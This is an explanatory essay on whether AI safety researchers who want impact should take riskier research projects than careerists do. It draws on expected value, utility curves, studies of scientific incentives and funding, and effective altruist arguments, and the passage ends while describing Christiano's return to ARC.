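# Should AI safety researchers who want impact take bigger risks than careerists? Risk neutrality and its limits in choosing research projects

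## What does it mean to be risk-neutral about research?

A risk-neutral person ranks her options by their average result, weighting each possible outcome by its probability, and ignores how widely the outcomes vary. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with limited time and money, have argued that people who want to do good should choose careers and projects in roughly this way. Most people don't choose like that in their own lives, and someone with a career to look after has decent reasons not to. The question comes up in AI safety because researchers there can often choose between work that will probably yield something modest and work that will probably yield nothing but would matter a great deal if it succeeded.

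Much of that work is alignment research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that others use the word differently. Some alignment researchers train models on human preferences, while others evaluate, monitor or verify what the models do (*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, 2026). The field is small. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, estimates in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control (keeping AI systems in check once they exist).

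### One researcher, two projects

Suppose one of these people has time for only one project and is choosing between two. The safe project has a 90% chance of producing 1 unit of progress, and the long shot has a 10% chance of producing 20 units. Either project produces nothing if it fails.

Laboratories don't measure alignment progress in units, so a unit here means whatever the safe project delivers when it works, such as a better test for one kind of deceptive behaviour in a model. The long shot, when it works, delivers something twenty times as useful.

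The expected value of a project is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability:

- Safe project: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 units
- Long shot: 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 units

A risk-neutral researcher takes the long shot, because the safe project would give her 1.1 fewer units on average, a loss of more than half. 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* makes the same comparison in lives. A 10% chance of saving 200 people is worth 20 lives in expectation and a 90% chance of saving 10 is worth 9, so the long shot is better by the same ratio.

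Expected value is easy to misread as a forecast. The long shot never produces 2 units. It produces 20 or, nine times out of ten, nothing, and a researcher who picks it should expect to finish with nothing to show. The 2 is an average over many such choices. If a hundred researchers each took a long shot of this kind, they would produce about 200 units between them on average, against 90 from a hundred safe projects. (How reliably they would get near 200 depends on whether their projects can fail independently of one another.)

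The probabilities are guesses too, and 80,000 Hours concedes that in practice people never know them with much confidence. With a prize of 20 units, the long shot matches the safe project when its chance of success is 4.5%, because 0.045 × 20 = 0.9. If the researcher thinks she has a 10% chance and really has 5%, the long shot is still slightly better, but at 3% it is worse. Errors of that size are fairly common, and 80,000 Hours cites a much larger one. In a survey of top-division American college basketball players, more than 75% expected to play professionally, and 2% did. A risk-neutral researcher therefore has good reason to worry about overconfidence. She corrects for it by lowering the probability and redoing the calculation, not by demanding a safety margin because the outcome is uncertain.

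### Spread

The two expected values don't show how widely the results scatter. The usual measure of scatter is variance, the probability-weighted average of the squared distance between each possible result and the expected value. For the safe project, the variance is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09. For the long shot, it is 0.1 × (20 − 2)² + 0.9 × (0 − 2)² = 36, or four hundred times as much. The square roots, which are in units of progress, are 0.3 and 6.

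Here, an option is riskier if its results are more spread out, whereas in ordinary speech a risky project is a dangerous one. Of the long shot's variance of 36, 32.4 comes from the 10% chance of a 20-unit success and only 3.6 from the 90% chance of getting nothing. The long shot counts as very risky mainly because it might go extremely well. No outcome in the example so far is worse than zero.

Risk attitudes are attitudes to this spread. Suppose the researcher has a third option, a guaranteed 2 units. If she is risk-neutral, she is indifferent between the guarantee and the long shot, since both average 2. If she is risk-averse, she prefers the guarantee, and would still prefer it if it were somewhat less than 2, because she is willing to give up some expected value for a more certain outcome. If she is risk-seeking, she prefers the long shot.

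### Why a careerist and an altruist choose differently

Economists usually explain risk aversion by diminishing returns rather than a dislike of uncertainty. People often benefit less from each additional unit of something than from the one before. 80,000 Hours points out that ten new friends aren't twice as good as five. Similarly, most people would rather have $10 million for certain than a 20% chance of $100 million, although the gamble is worth twice as much on average.

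Economists call value of this kind concave because its graph climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Value is convex when each further unit is worth more than the last, so the graph gets steeper. Linear value is the case in between, where every unit is worth the same and the graph is a straight line.

Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, builds this in with one change to the earlier sum. Instead of averaging the results themselves, the chooser averages what the results are worth to her. If u(x) is the worth of result x and p is its probability, then

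EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

and she picks the option with the highest total.

Now suppose the researcher is a careerist, who cares about what the project does for her own job, income and standing. Her personal benefit is ln(1 + units), the natural logarithm of one plus the progress made. (Adding one makes the benefit zero when there is no progress.) Nobody has fitted this convenient concave curve to real careers, but it behaves roughly as one would expect, with each unit of progress worth less to her than the one before. The first unit is worth 0.69, the second 0.41, and the twentieth only 0.05.

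The safe project then scores 0.9 × ln 2 = 0.62 and the long shot scores 0.1 × ln 21 = 0.30. She chooses the safe project, although she is maximising an expectation just as the risk-neutral researcher did. The long shot is worth as much to her as a guaranteed 0.36 units. For her to be indifferent between the two projects, the long shot's prize would have to grow from 20 units to 511, or its chance of success would have to rise from one in ten to about one in five.

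Value is linear for an altruist who cares only about how much alignment progress the world gets, if each unit of progress does the same amount of good. Her scores are the original 0.9 and 2, so she takes the long shot. In *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, Paul Christiano says his "knee-jerk response" is that twice as much money does twice as much good. The altruist's choice depends on whether safety progress is linear in the same way.

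| What a result is worth to the chooser | 1 unit | 20 units | Safe project scores | Long shot scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave: ln(1 + units) | 0.69 | 3.04 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Linear: the number of units | 1 | 20 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Convex: units squared | 1 | 400 | 0.9 | 40 |

(The scores are comparable along a row and not down a column, since each row has its own scale.)

In every row, the long shot wins exactly when 20 units are worth more than nine times as much as 1 unit, because the safe project is nine times as likely to succeed. To the altruist, 20 units are worth 20 times as much as 1 unit, but to the careerist they are worth only 4.4 times as much. A careerist whose returns diminished more slowly, so that 20 units were worth ten or twelve times as much as 1, would also take the long shot. Diminishing returns therefore make the safe project the better career choice only if they set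 in fast enough.

### The other thing called risk aversion

Someone could value every unit equally and still avoid a long shot because she dislikes uncertainty or cares especially about bad outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses two coffee drinkers to distinguish this attitude from diminishing value. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very large upside. If each is offered either one cup for certain or a coin flip between none and two, both take the one cup, the first because she has no use for a second and the other because she wants the guarantee.

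The EA Forum, an online discussion site for effective altruists, has an entry that calls the high-tolerance drinker's attitude "pure" risk aversion. A purely risk-averse person may choose the safer option even when the gamble would give her more, on average, of exactly what she values. Expected utility theory can't represent this attitude, because it can represent caution only by assigning less value to each additional good. It would have to describe the high-tolerance drinker as not much wanting a second cup, even though she does.

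Philosophers and decision theorists dispute whether pure risk aversion is rational. The EA Forum entry reports that it appears irrational under a variety of assumptions and that others can exploit people who choose this way, but that some have defended it. One defender is Lara Buchak, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry and the 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. Diminishing value, by contrast, is standard economics, and nobody in the debate objects to it.

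A researcher might play it safe because her employer stops being impressed after one good paper. If she decides to care only about the world's progress, and each good paper adds as much to it as the last, she no longer has that reason to be cautious. But if she plays it safe because she wants to be sure of having helped at all, switching to altruistic goals won't make her less cautious.

A related attitude is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds. The classic example is an urn of 90 balls, 30 of them red and the rest black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is, although they have no particular reason to think black is rarer. In the example of the two projects, the 10% chance is known, like the chance of drawing red. A real researcher's 10% for an untried idea is more like the chance of drawing black,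 so part of what feels like caution about risk may be discomfort with a number she partly guessed.

### What a cautious choice doesn't reveal

Other people can't tell which of these attitudes a researcher has from the project she chooses. If she picks the more dependable one, she might have concave personal benefits or dislike uncertainty, or she might have neither attitude and just think the long shot is worth less than its advocates do.

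A recent dispute over interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, shows how hard it can be to tell which research risk neutrality favours. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reports moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards problems it considers directly useful for making advanced AI go well. The team measures progress by empirical feedback on proxy tasks (smaller, testable stand-ins for the real problem), and it calls on other researchers who share its goals to make the same change. A critic replied in *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the EA Forum, that the argument is appealing but "quietly broken". The critic describes the older programme as a "slow burn bet" that real understanding of neural networks will pay off in ways nobody can specify in advance,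 and admits that it is hard to persuade people to make such a bet when they expect powerful AI soon.

This looks a lot like the choice between the safe project and the long shot, but the DeepMind team makes its case in terms of impact. It argues that, at the margin, more researchers should work this way because the work does more good, which is a claim about expected value. A perfectly risk-neutral researcher could join either camp, depending on how likely she thinks full reverse-engineering is to succeed, how much it would be worth and whether it would arrive in time. Neither side has put numbers on these, so the rule from the table can't settle the matter. Under that rule, if the pragmatic project were nine times as likely to work, a risk-neutral researcher would prefer the ambitious one only if its success were worth more than nine times as much.

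### Three kinds of bad result

In the example, the long shot and the safe project both yield zero if they fail, so failure is equally bad for either. Real projects can end badly in other ways, and 80,000 Hours, which urges its readers to aim high, treats those failures very differently from ones that yield nothing.

The mildest kind of failure is getting no result. The idea doesn't work, so the world gains nothing and misses whatever the researcher could have achieved with the other project. Expected value already accounts for this failure in full, as the 90% × 0 term in the long shot's sum, so subtracting something extra for the disappointment would count it twice.

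A loss to the researcher is a different matter. She may run out of money, lose her job, damage her health or spoil her reputation. A careerist cares about all of these for her own sake. An altruist has reason to care about them even if she gives her own comfort no weight, because if she burns out or can't get funding, she won't do the projects she would have done next. The calculations above cover only one project, so they leave out the loss of later ones. 80,000 Hours advises readers to deal with such risks before aiming high, for instance by building up savings and a backup plan.

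A project can also harm others, leaving the world worse off than if nobody had tried it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a social programme that was meant to reduce crime but turned out to have increased it. The expected-value formula can account for this by giving the harmful outcome a negative value, but the researcher has to think to include it. The two projects, as described, have no such outcome. If one of them did, "it will probably fail, but it could be huge" would no longer fully describe the gamble. 80,000 Hours recommends generally avoiding projects that might have a big negative impact and looking for the largest upside among the rest.

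## Why do researchers with careers to protect choose safer projects?

The careerist with the logarithmic curve preferred the safe project because each further unit of progress benefited her less than the one before. It is less obvious why a profession would reward its members that way. Funding agencies complain that they get too few bold proposals, so one might expect them to pay more for bold results. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, attribute the problem to what a scientific community can't observe about its members' work.

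### A community that sees only results

In their model, each scientist does one study and privately chooses how risky a project to attempt and how hard to work on it. A riskier project is more likely to leave her with nothing publishable, but it raises the average value of whatever she does publish. Working harder improves her chances of a good result at any level of risk. She dislikes effort because she would like some time off, but she doesn't dislike risk in itself, since a risky project is no more tiring than a safe one.

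The community then hands out jobs, money and prestige. It can't reward effort or boldness directly, because a CV lists publications, not hours worked or bold ideas that failed. Its budget is also limited, because public support depends on how much science the community produces. The scientists don't mind scientific risk as such, but they dislike gambling with their livelihoods, so each additional reward is worth less to them than the last.

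The research community has to give more to people who publish than to people who don't, because equal rewards would remove the career incentive to work along with the fear of failure. This also penalises researchers who worked hard on a bold project that failed, because without results the community can't tell them apart from researchers who did little work.

In the running example, an idle researcher always produces nothing, while a hard-working one produces nothing 10% of the time on the safe project and 90% of the time on the long shot. Failure on the safe project is therefore ten times as likely for an idle researcher as for a hard-working one. Failure on the long shot is only slightly more likely for the idle researcher, so it reveals little about whether someone worked. A researcher who wants to prove that she works can do so nine times in ten by choosing the safe project.

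The community could offset this by rewarding large discoveries far more than small ones. In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, the value of a reward to a scientist is the square root of its size. The risky project would produce a 20-unit result but is one-ninth as likely to succeed as the safe project, which would produce a 1-unit result. If failure earns nothing, a scientist prefers the risky project only when its reward is more than 81 times as large, because √81 = 9. Even then, nine out of ten scientists who chose it would get no reward.

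### The planner's bargain

Their example puts a number on the progress that science loses. A study with risk r and effort e, both between 0 and 1, yields something publishable with probability e × (1 − r), and published work is worth r on average. Expected output per scientist is therefore

s = e × r × (1 − r)

which is highest at full effort and r = ½, where it equals 0.25. Effort costs the scientist 0.1 × e², and the community has as much to hand out as its members produce.

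If the community could see each scientist's effort and level of risk, it would ask for full effort at r = ½ and pay her 0.25 whatever she found. That would be worth √0.25 − 0.1 = 0.4 to her. Now suppose it sees only results and pays each scientist exactly what her result is worth. She still makes full effort but chooses r = ⅓, because she maximises (1 − r) × √r rather than (1 − r) × r. Output falls from 0.25 to 0.222. Scientists would be better off if rewards were spread more evenly. The arrangement they like best lowers both effort and risk, and reduces output to about 0.203, roughly 19% below the maximum.

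Gross and Bergstrom compare this with an imaginary planner who cares first about scientific output and then about the scientists. The planner rewards major discoveries so generously, and minor ones so little, that everyone chooses r = ½ and works as hard as possible. Output returns to 0.25, but the scientists are worse off than under their own rules because too many end up with little to show for their work. Academics largely write their own rules through hiring norms and tenure standards, so they have no reason to adopt the planner's. The planner ranks reward schemes by how much progress the world gets, much as the altruist ranks projects.

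The model treats all scientists as identical and gives each of them a single study, and Gross and Bergstrom call both assumptions unrealistic. Real researchers can mix bold projects with dependable ones, and they often salvage something useful from a failure. They also build up a record, and a committee can tell bad luck from idleness more easily from ten results than from one. But real researchers also differ in ability and appetite for risk, and outsiders can't see those differences either, which makes good rewards harder to design. The proof covers only the case in which effort affects nothing but the chance of publishing. For a case in which effort has other effects too, Gross and Bergstrom give a second numerical example with the same outcome and acknowledge that exceptions are possible.

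How much of this applies to AI safety depends mostly on who can see how hard researchers work. When the community can observe effort, the bias towards safe projects disappears, even if risk stays hidden. A manager at a small research organisation who reads drafts every week knows who is working. Academic supervisors often know too, but Gross and Bergstrom argue that supervisors still reward people according to their standing in the wider field.

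The conclusion also depends on what observers are trying to learn. Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, models observers who want to know how able a researcher is. If safe work reveals nothing about her ability, and failures are as visible as successes, concern for her reputation doesn't generally make her cautious. Academia doesn't fit the second condition well, because failed projects usually leave no trace on a CV. Lukyanov predicts that making failures more visible would make researchers with high reputations less cautious. Some journals already do this through Registered Reports, agreeing to publish a study based on its design before anyone knows the result. Gross and Bergstrom welcome the idea but worry that reviewers who must approve a design in advance may reject ideas outside the mainstream.

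### Cautious choices when the pay favours risk

If rewards alone explained why researchers choose safer projects, people should take more risks when the rewards for risk are higher. *The Risk of Caution* (Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 191 business and finance master's students at the University of California, San Diego. Each student acted as head of a company's research division and ranked hypothetical projects that seven reviewers had scored from 1 to 5. The experimenters then drew each project's payoff at random from a bell curve with the same average and variance as the reviewers' scores. A project on which the reviewers disagreed could therefore turn out very well or very badly.

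Every participant received $15. The top 25% of scorers in each session won $25 and the top 10% won $100, with no penalty for a low score. So when two projects had the same average, the more variable one gave even a risk-averse student a better chance of a prize. Yet students chose the less variable project 75% of the time. In a second round, the experimenters printed the variance next to each project, which should have made the right choice easier, but students became even more cautious. On average, they were now more likely to pick a middling project with low variance than a high-scoring one with high variance.

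That last result most resembles the choice between the safe project and the long shot, because the students accepted a lower average score as well as a lower chance at the prizes. Confusion doesn't explain their caution well, since the 32% of students who left part of their budget unspent in a later round, a sign of inattention, were only somewhat more cautious than the rest. Attitude to risk was a better predictor. In a separate set of hypothetical gambles, 52% of the students were risk-averse, 36% risk-neutral and 12% risk-loving, and the risk-loving students avoided variable projects much less. The quarter of students who chose the most variable projects were three times as likely to win a prize as the quarter who chose the least variable.

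The stakes were small, though, and nobody's career depended on the outcome. Students may also have read disagreement among reviewers as a sign of low quality, although the instructions told them it meant more variable outcomes, both good and bad. And a spread of scores from 1 to 5 is a much milder risk than a 90% chance of nothing. The experiment is decent evidence that people are cautious partly out of habit, but weak evidence of how much that habit explains caution in real research. The habit may not be fixed, since the later journal version of *The Risk of Caution* adds treatments that suggest people can learn to choose better.

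### Longer money and safer jobs

Funders can also try to make failure less damaging to a researcher's career. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American nonprofit, appoints biomedical scientists for fixed terms (typically five years in the 1990s and seven more recently) and lets them change direction when an idea fails. Its first review is fairly lenient, and anyone it drops gets two more years of funding. The usual grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for a specified project for three to five years, and failure hurts the chance of renewal more than it does at the institute.

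Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who relied on NIH money. They dropped 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group and weighted the remaining prize winners to resemble the Hughes scientists. On their preferred estimate, appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. The Hughes scientists also moved further from their earlier topics and published 35% more "flops", papers that ranked lower for citations than anything they had written before their appointment.

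Azoulay and colleagues treat the flops as a sign of riskier bets, but flops rose by about as much as papers did, so the Hughes scientists may have had more flops simply because they wrote more. (The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different estimation methods.) Higher output is a weaker explanation for the jump in top papers, but there are others. Hughes scientists had more money, and per dollar they published no more than the NIH group. The institute had also picked them for their promise, and its judges may have recognised people who were about to branch out anyway. The study shows that generous, patient funding went together with more breakthroughs among elite biologists, but not how much of the difference came from tolerance of failure.

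Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to isolate the effect of a grant's length by asking 4,175 American professors how a hypothetical grant would change their work. They randomly varied its size from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years. Longer grants made professors more willing to pursue riskier projects, but only if they had tenure. Realistic changes of 15% to 30% in a grant's size or length moved the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The survey measured only what professors said they would do, and about 3% of those emailed answered, but the results fit the idea that a longer grant does little to encourage risk if the researcher may lose their job.

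Academics seem to take more risks once they have tenure. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 American academics for the five years before and after they got it. After tenure, they produced more novel, high-risk work, and about two-thirds took up at least one new topic. They also wrote fewer papers that reached the top 5% for citations in their field. These changes followed the year of tenure rather than age or experience, so ageing probably isn't the whole explanation. The drop in highly cited papers suggests that job security and bolder projects don't necessarily lead to more impact. Some of the drop may come from taking risks and some from tenured professors easing off, but citation counts can't separate the two.

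### What changes for someone who wants impact

A researcher who cares only about alignment progress can ignore the reasons to choose safer projects that concern credit. She doesn't mind if a colleague announces the result first, or if a failure makes her look lazy, unless that affects what she can do next. She also doesn't need a reward to work hard, because she wants the result itself. If everyone were like her and the community knew it, it could pay people the same whether they succeeded or failed, and would no longer have to choose between motivating effort and encouraging risk.

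Credit can also encourage risk. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) reports that scientists pass up most high-risk opportunities but still take more risk than they would if they were only maximising citations, as someone concerned purely with a stable career might. The most-cited papers, and papers by winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry, used novel strategies unusually often, though this doesn't show how many people tried the same strategies and failed. Some careerists take long shots because they want a prize, and an altruist who stops caring about prizes loses that motive along with the cautious ones. Her reason for taking a long shot has to be its expected value, perhaps along with the thought that cautious colleagues have neglected such projects.

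A researcher who wants impact still needs a living and the next job or grant. Funders can't see her motives or her effort, so they treat her like everyone else. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises work by Veugelers and colleagues, who found that European grant applicants with a record of risky research were less likely to win funding than applicants without one. They also found that winning a grant made early-career researchers more likely to do risky work but had no such effect on advanced researchers, which seems to conflict with what the professors in Myers and Tham's study said.

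*The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates competing labs and shows that selection can favour cautious science whatever the scientists' motives, because labs that do risky work have fewer successes that earn credit. Raising the reward for risky successes makes risk-taking more likely to spread.

If a funder renews only researchers who have produced something, the altruist, like the careerist, has a 90% chance of renewal after the safe project and a 10% chance after the long shot. Losing the job could leave her without an income and keep her from doing later projects, and some people do leave research after a failure. She has less reason to worry if she has tenure, savings or another employer waiting. The same is true if her funder follows the work closely enough to know that she tried hard, since the funder can then renew her after a failure without rewarding idleness.

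## Why would someone who wants impact be risk-neutral?

The altruist in the running example takes the long shot because each unit of progress is worth the same to her, however many she produces. Effective altruists argue that most people who want to do good are in roughly this position. They first made the argument about giving money, and it runs like this:

1. Helping twice as many people is twice as good.
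2. One person's contribution is small beside everything that others contribute to the same cause.
3. Within so small a range, the good she does is nearly proportional to how much she contributes.
4. She should therefore pick the option with the highest expected value.

Many of them add that other people are too cautious, so the best long shots are still there for anyone willing to take them.

Tomasik (2013), an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, argues that sparing ten animals is ten times as good as sparing one, even if the donor doesn't feel ten times as pleased. He thinks most people carry the caution they need with their own money over into their giving. They want to be sure of having some effect and hardly notice how large it is. An altruist who drops this caution can take careers that look too risky to others. She can also give everything to one charity, because splitting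 a donation lowers the expected good unless the charities are equally effective.

### Why a small share matters

Returns can diminish even for someone who cares equally about everyone, because a charity may help fewer people with its second million dollars than with its first. Tomasik's example is Vegan Outreach, which leaflets schools and had a budget of about $1 million. It presumably started with the best schools and staff, and additional money would then do less good. But returns diminish only slightly over a donation of a few hundred thousand dollars or less, so Tomasik treats them as basically linear for that donor.

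Paul Christiano gave a similar reason in his 2013 essay. His first reaction was that an altruistic investor should be risk-neutral, because his own money was minuscule compared with that of all the world's philanthropists. He said he might reconsider if few others would fund the causes he cared about.

The two projects show how much it matters that a researcher's share of total progress is small. Suppose the world's benefit from alignment progress is the natural logarithm of all the units anyone has produced, a concave curve like the careerist's. The value of the researcher's project then depends on how much progress existed before she started. The long shot is the better choice when 20 more units are worth over nine times as much as 1 more.

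| Units already produced | Value of 1 more | Value of 20 more | Ratio | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 3.045 | 4.4 | Safe project |
| 5 | 0.182 | 1.609 | 8.8 | Safe project, just |
| 10 | 0.095 | 1.099 | 11.5 | Long shot |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.182 | 18.3 | Long shot |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 19.8 | Long shot |

Every row uses the same curve. The careerist is in the top row because she starts with only one unit, the 1 in ln(1 + units), so her own project is nearly all she has. An altruist who joins a field that has already produced 1,000 units is in the bottom row, where 20 units are worth 19.8 times as much as 1, very close to the 20 times that a risk-neutral person would assume. So the altruist can believe that alignment progress has sharply diminishing returns and still choose projects almost as a risk-neutral person would.

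The table assumes that other people's total doesn't depend on whether her project works. Christiano corrected his first reaction on this point because investors tend to gain and lose together. The curve also has to be smooth. If progress is worth nothing until it reaches a required level, a small contribution may be worth nothing or a great deal, depending on how close the field is to that level.

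### When the share isn't small

Tomasik thinks risk neutrality is never completely right and can be badly wrong for small new charities. A new charity's first money determines whether it gets started, and its first few employees may be far better than anyone it could hire later. If it has only a few possible funders, he thinks they should be cautious, because it matters a lot that at least one of them has money when the charity needs it. If it has many, caution matters less, since one or two of them will probably do well.

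Value also stops rising in proportion to money when the sums are very large. He guesses that $1 billion would be at most 300 to 500 times as valuable to him as $1 million, because he would struggle to find hundreds of charities as good as the few he knows well. A 0.2% chance of $1 billion averages $2 million, so it would be worth twice as much as a certain $1 million if value were linear. On his guess, it is worth at most 0.6 to 1 times as much, so he should take the certain million.

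An AI safety researcher is somewhere between the leaflet donor and the start-up funder. She is one of about a thousand people in the field, but she may be one of three working on a particular idea. If the field's approaches are rough substitutes, so that progress on one makes another less necessary, her work is a small share of the whole field's effort, which is the relevant total. If her idea has to succeed on its own terms, the relevant total is the work on that idea, and her share is large. Tomasik suspects that a small research group can run into diminishing returns even when its newer staff are as good as the earlier ones, because the group works on the most important questions first.

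Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, made a related concession about money. In April 2022 he wrote a short description of an interview with Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, that set out Bankman-Fried's views on expected value. The journalist Matt Yglesias criticised it for presenting a mistake as effective altruist doctrine. In *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, Wiblin (2022) said the description was confusing and made the views sound like his own. He agreed with Yglesias that returns to money are certainly not linear at large scales, which is a reason for caution. He added that returns diminish sooner in niche causes, such as protecting the long-run future, than in global poverty, and most sharply for someone giving billions rather than millions.

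Although AI safety is one of those niche causes, Wiblin's correction is about donors large enough to change how much money a cause has, and hardly any individual researcher can do that.

### Limit downsides, target upsides

The argument reached a wider audience through *Be more ambitious*, which Benjamin Todd wrote for 80,000 Hours in November 2021. Besides the bet on saving 200 lives, Todd compares $10 million for certain with a 2% chance of $10 billion. Most people would take the $10 million, but he reckons that for someone who plans to give the money away, the gamble does about 20 times as much good in expectation.

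That figure assumes linear returns up to $10 billion. If Tomasik's discount for a thousandfold increase also applied here, the gamble would still do 6 to 10 times as much good as the certain sum, though this is a smaller advantage than Todd estimates.

80,000 Hours suggests the rule of thumb "limit downsides, target upsides" for choosing a career, and also for choosing a single project. The reader first rules out options that risk serious harm, then looks for the largest upside by comparing how each remaining option would turn out in its best 5% or 10% of outcomes.

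Comparing projects by their best 10% of outcomes can give a different answer from maximising expected value. In that top 10%, the long shot produces 20 units and the safe project 1, so the rule picks the long shot, which also has the higher expected value. But the rule would also pick a project with a 10% chance of 5 units over the safe project, even though the safe project has the higher expected value (0.9 against 0.5). The rule is reliable only where a few very large successes make up most of the average, as 80,000 Hours believes they do in research. Its advantage is that the reader can use it when she can't estimate the probability of success.

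Todd's article gives two further arguments for long shots. First, someone who tries an ambitious path may discover that she is better at it than she thought, and if she isn't, she can usually switch to something else without losing much. Second, most people don't aim high, so bigger goals attract less competition. He writes that founding a nonprofit with a $100 million budget is harder than founding one with $10 million, but not obviously ten times harder.

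Todd explains other people's caution with the example of an official who can fund programmes with a 10% chance of an amazing result. After five failures the official will probably lose the job, while a success might earn some praise or a modest raise. Five such programmes will all fail 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Gross and Bergstrom found the same asymmetry in science. As evidence, Todd cites the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's results, which money and careful selection may partly explain. He also thinks do-gooders are more often timid than overconfident, but describes this as an impression.

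Christiano made a subtler version of the neglect argument about startup founders. Investors can't tell whether a founder is working hard, so they make her carry much of the risk herself rather than spreading it among themselves. This should bother an altruist much less than it bothers an ordinary founder, so such opportunities tend to be undervalued. A researcher's long-shot project fits this description well, since most of what she stakes on it is her own effort.

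Tomasik similarly claims that cautious investors pay too little for risky assets, which leaves higher average returns for everyone else. He concedes that this may be false in practice, because the shares that swing most with the market may have earned less on average than steadier ones. Research has no market prices against which to test the claim. If others avoid long shots, the ones left should include some good ideas that people rejected as too risky, but also some that they rejected because they were bad.

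In June 2026, the article was still on the 80,000 Hours site and opened with the same warning about overconfident basketball players. From the start, Todd has asked readers to be sure that success is possible, that their downsides are limited and that the expected value is high. He recommends aiming slightly too high rather than slightly too low only to people who want impact.

### What experienced people told 80,000 Hours

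In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, people whose careers it admires discuss how much risk talented young people should take, and most of them think people are too cautious. One says that the effective altruism community respects anyone who does a bit of good, while with a 1-in-20 chance of a huge impact, "nineteen times out of twenty you're just wasting your time". This interviewee expects long shots to be neglected, and admits to finding them unappealing too.

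Others disagree, at least for some people. One person has told law students who hope to influence government that going straight to an ordinary nonprofit is the worst thing they could do, because a mainstream job would give them the credibility and connections they need later. An academic warns that someone who leaves the academic track, or even hints to a supervisor that she might, will find it hard to get back. The academic guesses that fewer than one in a thousand successful people in the field could have succeeded as a "lone wolf", and suspects that more lone wolves drop out before their first faculty job.

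The other common objection is that some people can't afford to take big risks. One interviewee says that working-class people are underrepresented in effective altruism and that a high-risk career is frightening for anyone with nothing to fall back on. Another would advise only exceptionally talented people to take the biggest risks, because someone will always recommend them for their next position, and thinks everyone else should keep a solid backup plan. A third makes exceptions for people in poor health or with a family to support.

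None of the dissenters denies that helping twice as many people is twice as good. They think that for some people the risky path is less likely to work than it looks, or that failing would close off better opportunities later. Both are reasons to recalculate the expected value with more of the consequences included.

The praise for risk-taking also comes from a skewed sample. One 80,000 Hours interviewee observes that people who were fairly risk-neutral about their careers seem to have done quite well. But 80,000 Hours chose its interviewees for their impressive achievements, and the interviewees mostly know people who are still in the field. People whose gambles ended badly are less likely to be in either group.

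### From money to the chance of catastrophe

Research is harder to add up than money. Two grants of $1 million add up to $2 million, but two alignment papers may duplicate each other or be useful only together. Some people in AI safety get around this by measuring research by how much it helps prevent the outcome they want to avoid.

In 2022 an interpretability researcher objected to a proposal that the field should treat its research like an investment portfolio. The reasoning was that if everyone backs the option with the highest expected value and it fails, the whole system fails. The researcher replied that investors spread their money only because they will accept a lower average return in exchange for less variance. AI safety probably shouldn't care about variance. Its aim is to make an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or something equally permanent) as unlikely as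 possible, so the right measure is the expected reduction in risk.

The arithmetic supports this. Suppose only two outcomes matter, catastrophe and no catastrophe, and avoiding catastrophe is worth V. A project that lowers the probability by Δ is then worth

Δ × V

and one that lowers it by twice as much is worth exactly twice as much. If the risk starts at 20%, a guaranteed cut of 0.4 percentage points leaves it at 19.6%. A 10% chance of cutting it by 4 points also leaves it at 19.6% on average, since 0.1 × 16% + 0.9 × 20% = 19.6%. Someone who cares only about whether the catastrophe happens has no reason to prefer one to the other.

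This makes value linear in the probability of catastrophe, but the argument needs value to be linear in research progress. A researcher produces methods, measurements and theorems, and someone has to judge how much these lower the risk. Twenty units of progress might lower it by five, twenty or a hundred times as much as one unit. Measuring value in probabilities removes the investor's reason for diversifying, but it doesn't settle whether research progress has diminishing returns.

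The researcher who rejected the portfolio analogy raised this too. The first few people to join a new line of work may each add more than the last, because research is very hard to do alone. Later ones add less, though nobody knows at what size that begins in a field so much smaller than machine learning as a whole. Returns could keep rising if alignment research reduces risk only once it is fully mature, and in that case everyone should work on the type of AI most likely to become dangerous. The researcher still leaned towards a diverse set of approaches, because the field would learn from trying them. A risk-neutral person can accept this reason, which differs from the investor's.

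### A 10% chance at ARC

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explains why he has gone back to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of why neural networks behave as they do. ARC hopes to find these explanations automatically, use them to predict how a model will act in situations it hasn't met in training, and then train it to avoid the predicted bad behaviour. The plan is a long shot because it depends on explaining a behaviour not being much harder than training a model to produce it, and he puts the odds of that at less than even.

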